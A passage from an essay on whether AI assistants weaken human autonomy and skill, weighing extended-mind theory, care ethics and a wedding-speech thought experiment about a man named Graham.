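- he automatically endorses what he finds there
- he consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is there because he did

They regard the last of these as open to argument, since people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

If they are right, a fall in unaided performance may not be a loss. Testing Ruth without her AI system would be like testing Otto without his notebook, or Inga after removing part of her memory. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) writes that it is people's "basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and urges them to see the threats and promises of AI in that light.

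The assistant on Graham's phone could meet the first two conditions. He might consult it about everything, and an occasional failure would matter no more than Otto's inability to read his notebook in the shower. The condition about automatic endorsement is more troublesome, because automatically endorsing a chatbot's fresh answer is what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Checking the answers more carefully would let Graham govern himself more, but it would also make the assistant less like Otto's notebook. Anything new the assistant tells him also fails the last condition, because he has never endorsed it before. His own notes and past decisions, stored in the assistant, would meet that condition.

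It also matters that a company owns the assistant and can change it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe new information if someone had tampered with his notebook, but don't give a definite answer. Either answer is a problem for Graham. If a tampered notebook is no longer part of Otto's mind, then the assistant may stop being part of Graham's whenever the company updates it without his approval. If it still is, the company can alter part of Graham's mind without asking him. Clark and Chalmers point out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too, but that would be a crime, whereas a company's terms of service normally allow it to update its product.

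A model that ran on Graham's own computer, stored his notes and changed only with his permission would come much closer to Otto's notebook. Even if that made the model part of his mind, it would not make him autonomous, because a prejudice he absorbed as a child is also part of his mind, and he may never have examined it. His autonomy depends on whether he can notice and correct what is wrong in his mind, whether it is stored in his head or on a computer.

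### A carer who sometimes says no

Russell's remedy for enfeeblement was a machine that sometimes refuses to help, as a parent does. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, argues that real care must help people look after themselves and each other, and eventually need no care. The Machine in Forster's story fails this standard because it meets people's needs while leaving them unable to live without it. The automated house in Ray Bradbury's story *The Veldt* (1950) also fails. After the father removes the picture-painting machine, his son sees no reason to learn to paint.

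An assistant that inferred what people want only from what they do would help a compulsive gambler to gamble. Christian suggests four grounds on which a carer, human or machine, might refuse a request. Suppose Graham asks his assistant to write every reply to his wife during a quarrel.

| Ground for refusing | What the assistant would appeal to |
|---|---|
| The carer's own preferences | A rule that its developer has set, like the rule against helping to build a bomb |
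| The person's future self | What Graham will be glad of in a year |
| The person's "higher" purposes | His wish for a closer marriage, over his wish to end the quarrel tonight |
| The person's objective good | What is good for him, whatever he wants |

Whichever of these grounds the assistant relies on, somebody has to decide what Graham's higher purposes are. The developer's rule at least makes it obvious who is deciding. If the assistant appeals to his future self, which sounds more respectful, it is appealing to someone its own advice will have partly shaped. If it spent a year teaching him to value calm above honesty, he might well thank it for a calm marriage. An appeal to his objective good requires the developer to pick a theory of well-being for him.

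For most adults, the best option is to ask them which tasks they want to keep. Graham could tell the assistant in advance that he wants to write to his wife in his own words, much as someone giving up smoking tells his friends not to offer him cigarettes. On a bad night, the assistant would remind him of this and ask what he most wants her to understand. If he still wanted a script, it would write one. This leaves him in charge and takes little time. But many people will never have thought about the question, so the developer's default settings will determine which tasks they keep.

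The guided tutor in the Turkish schools avoided this difficulty because everyone agreed that the pupils were there to learn mathematics. Graham's conversations with an assistant have no such agreed purpose. A parent's authority ends when the child grows up, but a company that sells subscriptions loses money when its customers stop needing its product. Training on users' ratings also encourages dependence if people prefer verdicts to questions.

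Companies have nevertheless begun to describe their products in terms of care. *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney) notes that Anthropic's published constitution says the company wants Claude to have good personal values. The University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026) objects that technology companies are defining care instead of the people who give or receive it. A nurse's definition would not tell an assistant what Graham's marriage is for either, but a nurse, unlike these companies, is not selling him a product.

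### Four skills that need practice

For Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the danger goes deeper than a carer with the wrong idea of someone's purposes. He holds that people do not have a finished set of values that a machine could discover and serve. They come to value things by caring about them, and he describes caring as four skills:

- **Receptivity** is being open to things that strike one as important before one has worked out their use, as when people fall in love.
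- **Articulation** is turning a vague sense that something matters, or is wrong, into words that one can share. The phrase "sexual harassment", for example, helped women to recognise mistreatment at work and organise against it.
- **Commitment under uncertainty** is staking oneself on a person or project without a guarantee, knowing that one may change along the way.
- **Coordination** is making requests and promises, holding each other to them and repairing the damage when someone breaks one.

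People keep these skills only by practising them, and there is always more to do for as long as they care about something. Rousse therefore thinks a machine can destroy what it is supposed to help with. A system that picks the best option, drafts the message and arranges the meeting takes away people's chances to practise. They might end up with everything they wanted and find that nothing mattered to them. He criticises current AI systems for "catering", or giving people whatever they ask for.

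His argument also bears on the utopias of games. A chess player commits to a move without knowing how it will turn out, and a football team has to coordinate. But players can walk away from most games without losing much, whereas a person who marries or has a child can't simply start again. Bostrom seems to have seen a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten highlights his brief suggestion of zones where machines would not rescue a climber who fell, so that the climb would carry a real risk.

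Rousse would keep AI systems that help people find their own words, see what is at stake and change their minds, so he and Christian want much the same assistant. But Christian's carer serves purposes that a person already has, if only dimly, while Rousse's assistant has to leave room for purposes the person does not have yet. Rousse would therefore be wary of an assistant that held Graham to everything he had said he wanted five years ago.

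He gives no evidence of how quickly any of the four skills fades. A mother who lets an assistant book the dentist will not stop caring about her son's teeth, and she may use the time to talk to him. People also practise these skills in many parts of their lives, so an assistant would have to take over a great deal before they had no chances left to practise. The argument is strongest for articulation, which chatbots already do for people. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted said afterwards that the words weren't theirs.

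Rousse probably goes too far, though, when he says that letting AI draft our messages breaks the link between a vague concern and a real commitment. For centuries, people who couldn't write dictated their letters to scribes, who often supplied the phrases. Nobody thinks these people loved their families less, although they did have to tell the scribe what they wanted to say.

### A wedding speech

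The host of Clearer Thinking described a case to Bostrom in which someone asks an AI to write a wedding speech and makes no effort himself. The couple might be disappointed even if the speech is very good. Bostrom agreed and said he thought such cases were common.

Suppose Graham's daughter asks him to speak at her wedding. If he writes the speech alone, it takes him three evenings and one joke fails. On the second evening he realises, and puts into words for the first time, that he most admires her for continuing to visit her grandmother after her grandmother had stopped recognising her.

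In another version, an assistant asks him when his daughter last surprised him, and he remembers the visits. It asks why they mattered to him, and he writes the speech from his answers. In the last version, he types in the couple's names and a few facts, and in ten seconds the AI produces a speech that makes half the room cry.

| Position | Graham writes alone | AI asks, Graham writes | AI writes alone |
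|---|---|---|---|
| Suits | A game, if he takes it on for the difficulty | A game with easier rules | No game |
| Bostrom | He does what his daughter wanted | He probably does | He doesn't, if she wanted his own words |
| Clark and Chalmers | He thinks with pen and paper | He thinks with the assistant's help | The speech does not express thoughts he already had |
| Christian | Good, if he can manage it | Good care | Poor care, unless he can't do it himself |
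| Rousse | He practises articulation | He practises it with support | He loses the chance to practise |

They all prefer Graham's own speech to the AI's, but for different reasons. Suits's reason fits this case worst, because Graham isn't writing the speech for the sake of difficulty. Writing it can't be a game by Danaher's definition either, since the speech serves something that matters. Danaher can object to the AI's speech without calling the writing a game, because he wants people to have more time for their families.

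Bostrom's reason no longer applies if the daughter would be happy with any good speech, but Rousse would still think Graham had missed something. A hedonist would disagree with both and say that Graham chose well if the guests enjoyed the AI's speech more, he was glad to be spared the work, and the daughter never found out. On a desire-satisfaction theory, he let her down even if she never found out, because she wanted to hear what he thought and didn't.

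The version with questions is harder to judge than the table suggests. *The Extended Mind* mentions a philosopher who does her best thinking as she writes. If Graham thinks in the same way, the questions prompt him to think, but a full draft would replace much of his thinking. He might still find the right word by rejecting a wrong one, for example if the draft called his daughter brave and he realised that she was never brave, only stubborn. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* for work like this, which falls between what a person intends from within and what comes from outside. How much of the speech is Graham's then depends on how reliably he would have noticed mistakes in the draft.

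### Which goods a machine can deliver

The value of some goods does not depend on who produces them. A patient is just as healthy whether an AI or Ruth finds the tumour. The same is true of food, safety, most information and free time. When machines produce these things better, people have a strong reason to let them.

Other goods consist partly in what a person does. A machine can teach Graham about his illness, but he does not understand it until he follows the explanation himself. The same is true of practical wisdom, skill, achievement, commitment and keeping a promise to a friend. A machine can only help with these, for instance by asking a question that leads Graham to apologise.

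The theories disagree about several goods that advanced AI would affect most:

| Good | Why a machine might provide it or leave it intact | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy under a perfect adviser | Graham wholeheartedly endorses the advice | He could not tell if it became bad |
| Achievement in games | Difficulty is valuable whatever the goal | Nobody needs the result |
| Meaning | Loving what is good is enough | A meaningful life has to produce something good |
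| Companionship | An AI companion could be kinder and more interesting than most people | It may have no feelings, and so no affection for anyone |

The host of Clearer Thinking said that talking to an AI companion would lose much of its meaning for him if the AI had no conscious experience. Bostrom wondered whether people who grew up with AI companions would consider this a hang-up of their parents' generation. They might, but if a generation stopped caring whether its friends had feelings, asking its members whether they were content would not show whether they had learned something or lost something.
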